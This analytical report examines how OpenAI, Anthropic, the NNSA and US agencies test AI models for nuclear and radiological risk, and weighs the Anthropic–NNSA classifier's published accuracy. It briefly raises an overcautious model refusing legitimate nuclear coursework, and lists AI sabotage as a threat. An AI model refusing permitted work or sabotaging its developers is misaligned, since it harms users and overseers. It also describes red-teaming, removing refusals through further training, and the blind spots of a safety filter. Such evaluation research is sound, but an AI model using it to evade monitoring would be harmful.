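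The change has a reasonable defence. A company that cannot tell whether an answer is right learns little from another score, and the score might falsely reassure the public. Admitting that the risk cannot be measured is more honest than publishing 74% next to a conclusion that the model gives no meaningful help. But OpenAI could have kept the category and asked people with security clearances to do the measuring, as Anthropic was doing with the National Nuclear Security Administration. OpenAI did say it would talk to US national security officials about how best to assess the risk.

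The defence is weaker for radiological weapons. OpenAI's reasons are mostly about nuclear weapons: classified designs, fissile material and the equipment to use it. Evaluators without clearances could test more of what matters for a radiological weapon, because much of it is not Restricted Data. OpenAI moved the two together and said it would prioritise nuclear risk because the potential harm is much greater.

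Not all commentators objected. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary that calls for stronger security commitments, mentions the new Research Categories among its less central points and says of them, "This seems good." Some of the sharper criticism of version 2 concerned persuasion, which OpenAI removed from the framework, while nuclear risk had only moved down a level.

### OpenAI's position in 2026

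OpenAI (2026) returned to the subject in its governance framework, published on 28 May 2026, because new laws required it to describe its safety practices. The document explains how OpenAI complies with California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice. The Preparedness Framework remained in force.

The legal definitions bring nuclear and radiological weapons back into scope, at least formally. The governance framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk as one of four categories, and its definition of severe harm includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A radiological attack could meet this threshold more easily than the Preparedness Framework's threshold of thousands of deaths.

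OpenAI then divides the category into three tiers of ability, but it wrote the upper two around biological and chemical threats. Tier 2 is for models that help novices to create "known biological or chemical threats", so it is unclear what nuclear weapons ability a model would need to move up from tier 1. OpenAI explains this in almost the same words that it used thirteen months earlier, in 2025, including the statement about classified contexts. It says that it will continue to develop threat models and consult national security officials.

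OpenAI's 2026 system cards follow its Preparedness Framework. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) rates the company's models in the three Tracked Categories. In September, OpenAI rated Astra in the same categories and judged that it had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and the High level for biological and chemical weapons, but not the High level in self-improvement.

The biology tests in the Astra card have much of what the 2025 nuclear tests lacked. OpenAI compares the model with human experts on all four tests for the High threshold and sets a warning score for each. On three of them, that score is roughly the 80th percentile of the experts' scores. SecureBio, an outside organisation, also ran its own tests. Biology evaluators still struggle at the top of the scale. OpenAI set some of its warning scores there partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and called the task difficult.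 But those experts could at least look at the test and say what result would be worrying, which nuclear experts with clearances may not be free to do.

In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise the Preparedness Framework again, but the changes it described were about monitoring, alignment and computer security.

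## Anthropic and the NNSA: testing Claude in a classified setting

OpenAI said that a comprehensive nuclear evaluation would require the Department of Energy's help, which Anthropic had already arranged. In 2024, Anthropic gave a version of Claude to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, and NNSA staff tested it on a classified computer system. These testers can know the correct answers, as Livermore's graders did in the 1960s, but the public has learned even less about their results than about Livermore's. Since a presidential order in February 2026, it has been unclear whether the tests continue.

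### How the tests work

Axios published the first public account, *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, in November 2024. Anthropic used its existing partnership with the cloud computing company Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use. Claude then ran in a Top Secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time).

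The location matters because ordinary use of Claude sends questions to computers outside the government's control, and a weapons scientist can't send a question there if it contains or hints at a secret. A correct answer might also count as Restricted Data under the born secret doctrine. On a Top Secret system, both the questions and the answers can stay with people who have clearances.

NNSA staff then red-team the model, choosing the questions and judging the answers. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic writes that the agency "shares only high-level metrics and guidance" with the company, to protect sensitive nuclear information. Anthropic does not explain in the card what the metrics measure.

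This arrangement suits the secrecy rules well because the marked answers stay inside the government. No grader has to confirm to an uncleared engineer that a particular sentence is right, and Anthropic gets only a general verdict.

However, a general verdict is hard to act on. In biology, Anthropic can read Deloitte's rubric and see which steps a model got right. A high-level nuclear score might show that a new model is more worrying than the last one, but not which answers caused the concern. Anthropic could train the model to refuse nuclear questions more broadly, but it acknowledged in August 2025 that an overcautious system might refuse to help with legitimate nuclear engineering coursework. It therefore has to rely on the NNSA's guidance, which led, after a year of red-teaming, to a filter that labels nuclear conversations as concerning or benign.

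### The start date and the models

Anthropic has given two start dates for its partnership with the NNSA. It dated the formal partnership to February 2024 in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and again in the Opus 4.6 card. But in its August 2025 post, Anthropic wrote that the partnership began "last April", which must mean April 2024 because the post also describes a full year of red-teaming.

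Anthropic and the NNSA most likely made an agreement in February and began testing in April. Axios reported that the NNSA had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April. Anthropic released that model in March 2024, which also fits a gap between the agreement and the first tests.

Claude 3 Sonnet and its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are the only models publicly known to have gone through the process. Anthropic unveiled Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and the NNSA was due to test it until the pilot programme ended in February 2025. The partnership continued after the pilot, but in later statements Anthropic refers only to "our AI models". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists eleven models released after Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA appears to have said which of these the agency tested, or whether it finished testing them before their release.

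It is also unclear which version of each model the NNSA received. If the agency tested a version that refused dangerous questions, its results reflect the model's safeguards as much as its knowledge. Results can differ greatly between versions that refuse and versions that don't, as OpenAI found with o1.

### No nuclear tests of its own

Anthropic runs no internal evaluations for nuclear or radiological risk, whereas OpenAI has two sets of multiple-choice questions. Anthropic also does not publish the results of the NNSA's evaluations. It therefore avoids publishing a score that might falsely reassure people, but outsiders have no public results to compare across models.

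Anthropic's safety policy made the decision matter more. The Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company published in 2023, was built on what Anthropic calls "if-then" commitments, which required stronger safeguards if a model reached a certain level of ability. Until February 2026, its weapons thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together. A model reached the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. It reached the higher one, called CBRN-4, if it could substantially help a state programme with moderate resources. Anthropic measured the help in both cases against what people could do with the tools available in 2023.

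For nuclear weapons, only the NNSA could properly judge whether a model had met the "if" condition. The system cards don't show how its judgment figured in the decision. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic concludes that the model does not cross the CBRN-4 threshold, but the reasons it gives are about biology. In one trial, for example, people using the model still made errors that would have ruined their laboratory procedures. That is no evidence about whether the model could help a state's nuclear weapons programme, the kind the Nth Country Experiment had studied.

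Anthropic was not confident about the conclusion. It wrote that it had a limited understanding of the threat actors and the relevant abilities, "partly because of information access restrictions". It was discussing the whole CBRN-4 threshold, so the remark may have had little to do with the NNSA. But it shows that after two years of working with the agency, the company still lacked some of the information it wanted.

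### What the arrangement solves

The main advantage of classified testing is that the graders can know the answers. A weapons scientist should be able to spot a fluent but wrong answer, and can recognise a correct one that appears in no public source. An uncleared grader may misjudge both kinds of answer, which makes their marks unreliable. The NNSA can also write questions about steps that the open literature does not explain, which neither OpenAI nor its outside experts could safely do.

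The NNSA also has experience beyond weapon design. Wendin Smith, an NNSA official responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, told Axios in 2024 that the agency was assessing whether AI could produce outputs that posed "nuclear or radiological risks". An organisation with specialists in both weapon design and counterterrorism is better placed than any single grader to cover nuclear and radiological weapons, provided that it assigns both kinds of specialist to the task.

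Only a tester with a clearance could find out whether Claude repeats secrets that officials released by mistake. Anthropic trains Claude partly on public information from the internet, and some public documents contain such secrets, as the GAO found in the 1970s. If a model repeated one, an NNSA tester might recognise it, while an outside tester would probably see an ordinary technical claim.

### What it leaves open

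The first gap is that neither Anthropic nor the NNSA has published a nuclear score, rating or type of answer that would count as crossing the threshold for dangerous ability. Anthropic's old policy described that ability only in words. It is also unclear whether the NNSA sets a limit before each test or forms an overall impression afterwards.

There is also no public baseline. NNSA staff would make a poor control group because they already know what a user might learn from the model. They can judge whether an answer is correct and how hard it would be to find elsewhere, but they can't easily judge how much the model would help a beginner, who would ask different questions and might not notice a mistake. Expert questioning may therefore overstate the help a beginner would get, as Zhang and colleagues' biology results suggest. Erring in that direction is reasonable in a safety test, but expert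 questioning does not measure uplift.

Outsiders can't repeat the work either. They would need clearances, a suitable computer system, the NNSA's questions and the same version of the model. The government could still arrange a partial check by having a second team, perhaps from another weapons laboratory, mark the same answers without seeing the first team's marks. Officials could publish only how often the teams agreed, which would give readers some evidence of how reliable the grading was while revealing almost nothing about weapons.

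Anthropic and the NNSA have withheld some information that the secrecy of the answers does not explain. OpenAI disclosed how many experts questioned o1, how many conversations they held and how they rated them. The NNSA could presumably reveal the number of testers, the hours they spent and the models they examined without helping a weapons designer. Even Livermore treated the Nth Country team's success as unclassified, but there is no comparable public statement about Claude. Anthropic told Axios in 2024 that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could do their own testing. It may have done so, but the findings are not public.

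The Opus 4.6 card calls the partnership a demonstration of "rigorous third-party testing". The testers are a third party with unusual expertise, but readers have to take the rigor on trust because it depends on the threshold, the baseline and the questions, which they cannot see.

### The critics in WIRED

The best-known criticism appeared in October 2025 in WIRED's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, doubted that the tests showed what Anthropic implied. She argued that if nobody had trained Claude on sensitive nuclear data, NNSA staff could question it at length and find little because it lacked the data, so the result would not show that their questions had been thorough.

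Her objection is easier to assess with numbers. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a model can help with a secret step, and the testers then find nothing. If their questions would catch that ability 90% of the time, the chance that the model has it falls to about 2%. If the questions would catch it only 30% of the time, the chance falls to about 15%. The public doesn't know what the NNSA found or how sensitive its tests are, so an outsider can't tell which case is closer to the real one.

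But Khlaaf's point weakens some conclusions more than others. A model that fails because it never saw the relevant data is still unable to help. Its failure doesn't show, though, that the same questions would detect a more capable successor's ability to help, or that they cover everything a filter should look for.

A model might also reach sensitive conclusions without sensitive training data. Howard Morland and the Livermore physicists worked from unclassified sources, and the government treated what they produced as secret. In biology, the experts who red-teamed Claude Mythos Preview for Anthropic in early 2026 found it strong at combining published work, potentially from several fields, and weaker at devising new approaches. If the same is true in nuclear physics, a lack of secret training data gives only partial protection. The NNSA would then have good reason to test such a model even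 if earlier models had contained no sensitive information.

Khlaaf also questioned whether largely unregulated private companies should have access to such sensitive government information. The red-teaming seems designed to limit that access, since the model goes into the classified system and very little information comes back out. The concern applies more to the agency's guidance, because safeguards improve as the company learns more about what to block. If the agency told Anthropic nothing, it would protect its secrets, but Anthropic could do very little with the tests.

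Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists, whom WIRED also interviewed, was more sympathetic. He was not very worried about current models in most cases, but thought it prudent to prepare because nobody knew what models would be able to do in five years. He wanted Anthropic to give more detail about the risks it had in mind, and noted that classification makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much such work achieves.

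Anthropic replied that much of its safety work is meant to anticipate future risks. That fairly answers the charge that today's models know too little to matter, but it does not explain how anyone could tell whether the tests were thorough. The NNSA's reply stressed its expertise in nuclear and radiological security, as had its statement to Axios a year earlier. Khlaaf's first objection was not about the agency's expertise, however, since experts can still ask too few questions or ask good ones of a model that lacks the relevant knowledge.

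### The order of 27 February 2026

The partnership then became involved in a separate dispute over how the military could use Claude. In July 2025 the Defense Department had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, and by early 2026 it was demanding the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or to employ weapons without human involvement. On 27 February, about an hour before the department's deadline, President Trump told federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with the company's technology, but gave them six months to phase it out (Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

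Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, also designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Private contractors run the Energy Department's weapons laboratories, which also work for the military, so the ban, read literally, might have covered the laboratories that worked with Anthropic on its filter.

An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology", which left open whether the tests would continue. Taken literally, Trump's order covered them, because red-teaming Claude requires using it. But the phase-out gave the agency until late August to finish work in progress or ask for an exception.

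The tests were vulnerable because the government was also one of Anthropic's customers. When Anthropic described its past work with the Energy Department, it listed the nuclear filter next to the introduction of Claude at the Livermore laboratory. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, said during the dispute that agencies were already using Claude widely, including in classified settings, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech over AI safety*. The testing and the commercial work also overlapped in purpose. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described the partnership with the NNSA as a search for ways to deploy Claude safely in Top Secret environments. By barring the government from buying Claude, a president could therefore also stop it, perhaps unintentionally, from checking whether the model was dangerous,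 even though the public could still use it.

### The court case and the thaw

Anthropic challenged the supply chain designation in court. It lost an early attempt to block the designation, according to the title of a video published with *Newsom bets California government on Anthropic AI* (Chakraborty, 2026). On 27 August, six months after Trump's order, a US judge sided with the company in its dispute with the military, according to *Anthropic Back in Trump’s Favour, Says US Commerce Chief* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

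That ruling does not settle what happened at the NNSA, which is part of the Energy Department, not the military. A court might also stop the government from punishing a company but not require any agency to work with it. Even if Anthropic won its case completely, it would need the NNSA's consent to continue the tests.

Political relations had begun to improve well before the ruling. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reports that the White House led a thaw after the argument with the Pentagon, but Anthropic's strongest models went offline in June because of a separate dispute. At the start of July, the Commerce Department lifted the export controls that had caused the shutdown, according to *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026). In early September, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signalled that the company was back in favour.

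Nextgov reported in June that parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and has no connection with the NNSA, had lost access to Claude Mythos 5 because of the supply chain dispute. Some government users therefore still had Anthropic's newest models more than three months after the order, so the NNSA may have kept access for a while too.

Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA appears to have announced whether the nuclear tests stopped, continued or resumed. The best clue is in the 7 April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, where Anthropic writes that it gave the model to outside groups, "including government organizations", for testing on several risks, among them chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic's own staff first received an early version on 24 February, so much of the outside testing probably happened after Trump's order.

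The Mythos Preview card does not name the government organisations. The NNSA could have been one of them, but so could the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, or Britain's AI Security Institute. The Opus 4.6 card, published two months earlier, named the NNSA and described the partnership in a section on nuclear and radiological risk, which the Mythos Preview card does not have.

### Nuclear risk in Anthropic's revised policy

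The missing section may have little to do with the dispute, because Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The new weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. One is for existing weapons, and the other is for new ones that could do far more damage than the COVID-19 pandemic. Anthropic presumably began a revision of this size well before the end of February, so Trump's order is unlikely to have caused it.

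In the Risk Report that accompanied the new policy, Anthropic says it wanted to concentrate on a few threats, and it chose four: the two kinds of chemical and biological risk, sabotage by AI models, and the automation of research. Its criteria do not mention nuclear weapons, but two of them could explain why Anthropic did not choose that threat. Anthropic looks for threats where AI has a clear role beyond other technologies and existing conditions, and the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon may still be getting the material. It also gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change this, and no terrorist group has ever used a nuclear weapon.

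Testing is still useful under both criteria. The Nth Country Experiment and Anthropic's old CBRN-4 threshold were both about states, which can obtain the necessary material. Deciding whether AI changes the historical pattern also requires the kind of evidence the NNSA was collecting.

The policy still partly covers nuclear weapons. Its threshold for automated research applies to models that could dramatically speed up the work of large expert teams, and the Mythos Preview card gives weapons development as one example of a field where this would be dangerous. But a model well below that threshold could still help a small group or a modest state programme considerably.

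The rewrite makes any further NNSA results less binding. A bad enough nuclear result would in principle have obliged Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards under the old policy, but is now evidence for the company to weigh. Anthropic writes that it included the outside testers' findings on Mythos Preview in its overall risk assessment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the new risk reports but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". The NNSA's tests were an exception, because an outside body with its own expertise judged the results.

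Ten months earlier, OpenAI had similarly moved nuclear risk out of its Tracked Categories, partly because nobody could study the risk fully outside a classified setting. Anthropic had access to such a setting and to graders who knew the answers, but it still left nuclear weapons out of its new weapons thresholds.

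## The Anthropic and NNSA classifier: checking a filter without sharing secrets

The NNSA's red-teaming produced almost nothing that outsiders could read, but it led to a tool with published test results. On 21 August 2025, in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, Anthropic announced a classifier, an automated system that labels conversations about nuclear weapons. It works like a spam filter, but looks for conversations that might help someone develop a weapon. Anthropic built it with the NNSA and the Energy Department's national laboratories, although the NNSA could not share its secrets with the company and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations.

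Anthropic and the NNSA limited what experts had to reveal by checking labels on conversations instead of grading answers. Saying whether a conversation is worrying reveals much less than saying whether an answer about weapons is correct. The results therefore measure how well the classifier agrees with the NNSA, but they don't measure how much Claude would help someone working on a weapon.

### Indicators, prompts and labels

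The NNSA used its red-teaming to write a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation may be about developing nuclear weapons rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list is controlled, so the NNSA restricts who receives it, but it is not classified, so Anthropic's staff could read it and build software from it.

Anthropic then needed test conversations with known labels. Real user conversations would have made the most realistic test, but giving them to a national security agency would have exposed users. The NNSA's own conversations with Claude had taken place on a Top Secret system and presumably had to stay there. So Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate synthetic conversations, some concerning and some benign. It generated more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

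Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which confirmed that the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response to the NNSA's comments, and they repeated the process.

This gave Anthropic a form of ground truth checked by people who knew the classified physics, which OpenAI's multiple-choice questions lacked. It also fits the government's no-comment rule better than marking answers would, because labeling a question "concerning" does not confirm any technical claim. A question can be concerning even if everything the asker believes about weapons is wrong.

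The list had to be safe to share, so it may be less complete than one the NNSA would write for its own use, and only the agency can know how much difference that makes.

Anthropic does not say whether the NNSA's reviewers labelled the prompts themselves before they saw the expected labels and the scores. Reviewers who see a proposed label first are more likely to accept it. Anthropic also does not say whether the final results come from fresh prompts. Axios reports that the company used the synthetic prompts both to train and to test the classifier. If the same prompts, or close variants, served both purposes, the classifier would probably do worse on new ones.

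### What the percentages imply

In the August 2025 results, the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms on the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. All of its errors were concerning prompts that it missed, though Axios first reported them as benign conversations labelled harmful and later corrected the story.

Anthropic did not publish how many prompts were concerning and how many were benign, but readers can estimate both numbers from its error rates. The classifier missed 5.2% of the concerning prompts, and these misses were its only errors, amounting to 3.8% of all labels. If *c* is the share of prompts that were concerning, then 0.052 × *c* = 0.038, which makes *c* about 73%. In a test of 300 prompts, roughly 220 would have been concerning and 80 benign, and the classifier would have missed 11 or 12. Rounding alone allows a share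 anywhere from about 71% to 75%, and the counts assume that Anthropic calculated its percentages from all the prompts that FedScoop mentions.

The detection rate is fairly precise on this estimate. With about 220 concerning prompts, a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 91% to 97%.

The result of no false alarms is much less precise, because only about 80 prompts could have produced one. A classifier that wrongly flagged 4% of benign prompts would still make no errors on 80 of them about one time in 26 (0.96^80 ≈ 0.038). By the usual statistical standard, the test is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 4%. Anthropic took the result to suggest that the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, but 80 prompts are too few to show that.

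Both calculations also assume the prompts are independent. Anthropic generated hundreds of them from a set of examples, so many may have been variations on the same idea. If so, the test contained less information than its size suggests, and the true uncertainty is wider than calculated.

### False alarms when real cases are rare

About three-quarters of the test prompts were concerning, but almost no conversations in ordinary use are, so a larger share of alarms would be false in ordinary use than in the test. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 is concerning and that the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Both rates are invented, since Anthropic has published neither. Among 100,000 conversations, the classifier would raise about 100 false alarms and probably catch the one real case. About 99% of its alarms would be false, even though it labelled 99.9% of benign conversations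 correctly.

The table repeats the calculation for 10 million conversations, of which 100 are concerning, and assumes that the classifier catches 95 of those. The last column gives the number of benign test prompts the classifier would have to process with no false alarms for a tester to be 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate is no higher than the one shown.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Benign test prompts needed |
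|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 400,000 | 0.02% | about 75 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | about 1% | about 3,000 |
| 0.001% | 100 | about half | about 300,000 |

So a test with 80 benign prompts is far too small to show whether most alarms would be real. But NNSA staff could hardly check 300,000 prompts by hand.

The first row is probably too pessimistic for the actual classifier. The benign test prompts were presumably about nuclear subjects, but most people use Claude for things like programming and email, which a nuclear filter should rarely flag. If one conversation in 1,000 is an innocent one about a nuclear subject, and the classifier wrongly flags 4% of those and nothing else, it raises only about four false alarms for each real case. The ratio depends heavily on how often the classifier flags the far more numerous conversations unrelated to nuclear physics, which the published test does not appear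 to have measured.

Overall accuracy is also a poor summary of the filter's performance because concerning conversations are rare, although Anthropic's announcement and much of the press coverage led with "96% accuracy". The figure depends on the mix of prompts. With the same two error rates but equal numbers of concerning and benign prompts, accuracy would have been 97.4%. If one conversation in 100,000 is concerning, a filter that labels everything benign catches nothing but is right 99.999% of the time.

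### What happened on real conversations

By the time of the announcement, Anthropic was running the classifier on part of Claude's traffic as what it called an experimental addition to its safeguards. It reported that the classifier "still performed well", although real conversations were more complex and surprising than the synthetic ones. It published no count of conversations or alarms to support this judgment.

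The classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about events in the Middle East, at a time when those events had put nuclear weapons in the news. Anthropic corrected these errors with hierarchical summarisation, a second stage that reviews several flagged conversations together. The extra context allowed this stage to identify the conversations as harmless discussions of current events.

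A second stage can greatly reduce the base-rate problem. Suppose it dismisses 99% of the 10,000 false alarms in the table's middle row and keeps 90 of the 95 real ones. That leaves 100 false alarms and 90 real ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms are right. These rates are also invented, and the improvement depends on how well the second stage handles the cases that the first gets wrong. News discussions are probably among the easier cases, because a reviewer can recognise them without any knowledge of weapons. A technical conversation that could come from either a student or a weapons programme would be harder, and Anthropic's reviewers do not have the NNSA's classified knowledge.

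Anthropic's example of a correct alarm is an accidental test by its own staff. Red-teamers who did not know the classifier was running sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts as part of their routine work, and the classifier flagged the prompts. This is better evidence than the synthetic test in one respect, because nobody wrote the prompts with the classifier in mind. But Anthropic does not report how many prompts the red-teamers sent or whether the classifier missed any. It also gives no example of the classifier catching a real user who was trying to develop a weapon, though there may have been no such users.

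Deployment can reveal false alarms because people review what the classifier flags, but it reveals very little about misses because nobody normally reviews the rest. If one conversation in 100,000 is concerning and the classifier misses 5.2% of those, only about one unflagged conversation in two million is a miss. Finding even a few by random checks would mean reading millions of private conversations, so the detection rate will have to come from artificial tests while real cases are this rare.

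### Agreement with the NNSA and uplift

The 94.8% detection rate is the share of prompts with an NNSA-confirmed "concerning" label that the classifier also labeled concerning. It does not measure the quality of Claude's replies. A question is equally concerning whether Claude refuses it, answers it wrongly or answers it correctly, so a classifier could get a perfect score even if the model it monitors could provide no useful information about weapons.

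Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief scientist, who also criticised the NNSA's red-teaming, made a similar objection to the classifier. The institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, a short summary of the WIRED article on her views, says she considers Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon "both a magic trick and security theater". She argues that the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

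I think she is right that the classifier's accuracy isn't evidence that it reduces any danger. But "moot" goes too far, because a company may want to know that someone is trying to develop a weapon even if its model can't help them.

To measure the classifier's effect on uplift, evaluators would have to compare what people achieve with Claude when the safeguard is on and off, and they would again need graders with clearances.

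The published results are also limited to nuclear weapons. Anthropic does not report separate figures for conversations about radiological weapons, or say whether the indicators cover them.

### Use by other companies

Anthropic hoped the project would be a blueprint for other developers, and said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. The software may be easy to implement, but a company would also need the controlled list, and would need the NNSA to confirm labels for its own version, since a different classifier with different users will make different mistakes. Anthropic's announcement likewise describes the blueprint as something for developers to use in partnership with the agency.

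It is unclear whether any other company has done this. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum mentioned keyword-flagging classifiers as one possible safeguard and linked to Anthropic's account, but named no company that had adopted the method. Companies could be using it without announcing it. According to its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page, the Forum releases material on this subject only after expert review, because a publication could spread dangerous information or draw attention to it.

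President Trump's order of February 2026 made the NNSA's continued help less certain, at least for Anthropic. The company could keep running the classifier it had already built, because the order restricted federal agencies' use of Anthropic's technology, not the company's own use. But without the agency, nobody with access to the secrets could check a new version or update the indicators. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists real-time classifiers among the protections against chemical and biological weapons but has no section on nuclear risk. It is not public whether the nuclear classifier still covers only part of Claude's traffic or whether the NNSA has checked it since 2025.

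## The US government's testing programme

The NNSA began testing Claude in early 2024 under an agreement with Anthropic. That October, President Biden ordered the Department of Energy to build a standing programme that could test any developer's models for nuclear and radiological risk. President Trump rescinded the order in June 2026 and issued two directives, one on the government's use of AI and one focused on cyberattacks. The NNSA may still be testing models, but neither directive's public text requires it to.

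### The October 2024 memorandum

The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) divided the testing of commercial models among several agencies. The AI Safety Institute, a new body in the Commerce Department, would lead unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The memorandum excluded nuclear risk from the institute's remit and assigned it to the Department of Energy. According to the department's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission*, its role was to lead nuclear risk testing for the whole government through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA).

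The NNSA had 120 days to "seek to develop" a way to test models quickly for nuclear and radiological risks. It would run classified and unclassified tests, using Restricted Data and classified information about threats. The programme would include automated tests and red-teaming by people. It would also have the legal and technical means to move models into secure facilities, including government models, companies' proprietary models, and models that anyone can download.

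An automated test of this kind could resemble OpenAI's multiple-choice sets, but people who know the classified answers would write it. Developers could then compare successive models on the same questions, which is hard to do with red-teaming alone.

Biden also required the department to finish an initial evaluation within 30 days of the NNSA receiving a model "at an appropriate classification level". Time spent transferring the model to the classified system would not have counted towards the limit. The testers would examine the model more or less as the developer supplied it and, where appropriate, after further training or other changes that might improve its performance. Such changes can remove refusals and reveal abilities that don't show in an ordinary version.

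The results would go to the President at least once a year, in an assessment with three parts:

- a summary of the findings for each model
- a recommendation on whether anyone needed to take corrective action
- a statement on whether the tools and methods were adequate

Corrective action could include steps to prevent the unauthorised disclosure of Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act. Biden's officials evidently thought that a commercial model might disclose such data, but they did not say whether a model's own output could be "born secret", meaning classified from the moment it is generated.

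Developers would learn less than the President. Agencies had to share their results with the AI Safety Institute within 30 days, as far as the secrecy rules allowed. If any agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would pass the finding and any recommendations to the developer, but Biden made no provision for telling the public. Because of the secrecy rules, the institute might have seen only part of the evidence for a nuclear problem it reported to a company.

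All the deadlines fell after Biden left office on 20 January 2025. The NNSA's testing capability was due by 21 February, the first evaluation by 22 April and the first assessment for the President by 21 July. No public information shows whether the department met these deadlines.

Biden also told agencies to reconsider how they declassify documents, because AI systems had already extracted hidden information from redacted and anonymised data. The heavily redacted reports on the Nth Country Experiment, for example, could be vulnerable to this.

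### The TRAINS Taskforce and CAISI

Four weeks after the memorandum, the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, its first members included the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Department of Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and the Department of Energy with ten of its laboratories. Its subjects included radiological and nuclear security, and its members were to develop tests and carry out red-teaming together.

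The taskforce brought weapons specialists into regular contact with the officials who deal with AI companies. Those officials had models to test, the laboratories had the nuclear answers, and neither had both. By May 2026, its members came from more than ten agencies.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and said it would still "lead unclassified evaluations". The following month, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan listed nuclear and radiological weapons among the risks that the government should evaluate in frontier models, with CAISI in the lead. The plan is a policy statement and has no deadlines like those in Biden's memorandum.

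CAISI's testing depends on voluntary agreements. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the arrangement in general terms. The developer supplies the model, sometimes before release, and CAISI tests it. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, giving feedback through TRAINS.

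Developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, but they may not always do so, and a model with reduced safeguards may still refuse the questions that matter most.

The agreements also support testing in classified environments, so the NNSA could test a Google, Microsoft or xAI model without negotiating a separate partnership like the one it had with Anthropic. NIST does not say whether the NNSA has done so.

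CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. NIST gives no breakdown by company, subject or level of classification, so it is possible that none of the evaluations covered nuclear risks. It is also unclear what counts as one evaluation, since a model tested for cyber, biological and chemical risks could count once or three times.

### A cloud for Restricted Data

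On 30 June 2026, the NNSA (2026) announced a cloud computing system for Secret Restricted Data, built with Amazon Web Services. It was the first cloud authorised to handle such data across the NNSA, and it connects laboratories and factories that are far apart.

The NNSA lists the system's uses as developing products, engineering, simulation, data analysis, and its part in the Genesis Mission, a national effort to apply AI to science. The list does not include testing AI models, although the system seems well suited to it, since specialists at several sites could mark the same answers. The listed uses involve AI helping weapons scientists. A model that is useful to them has presumably shown some competence in their field, but it may not help an outsider, and the announcement does not mention any plan to find out whether it would.

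### The two directives of June 2026

Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June and a national security memorandum on 5 June. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026), an article for the Arms Control Association, describes the two as signs of a more cautious approach after a period of leaving companies largely alone. That description is fair for cybersecurity, but the two documents had nearly the opposite effect on testing AI for nuclear risks, because they removed the only detailed public instructions the NNSA had.

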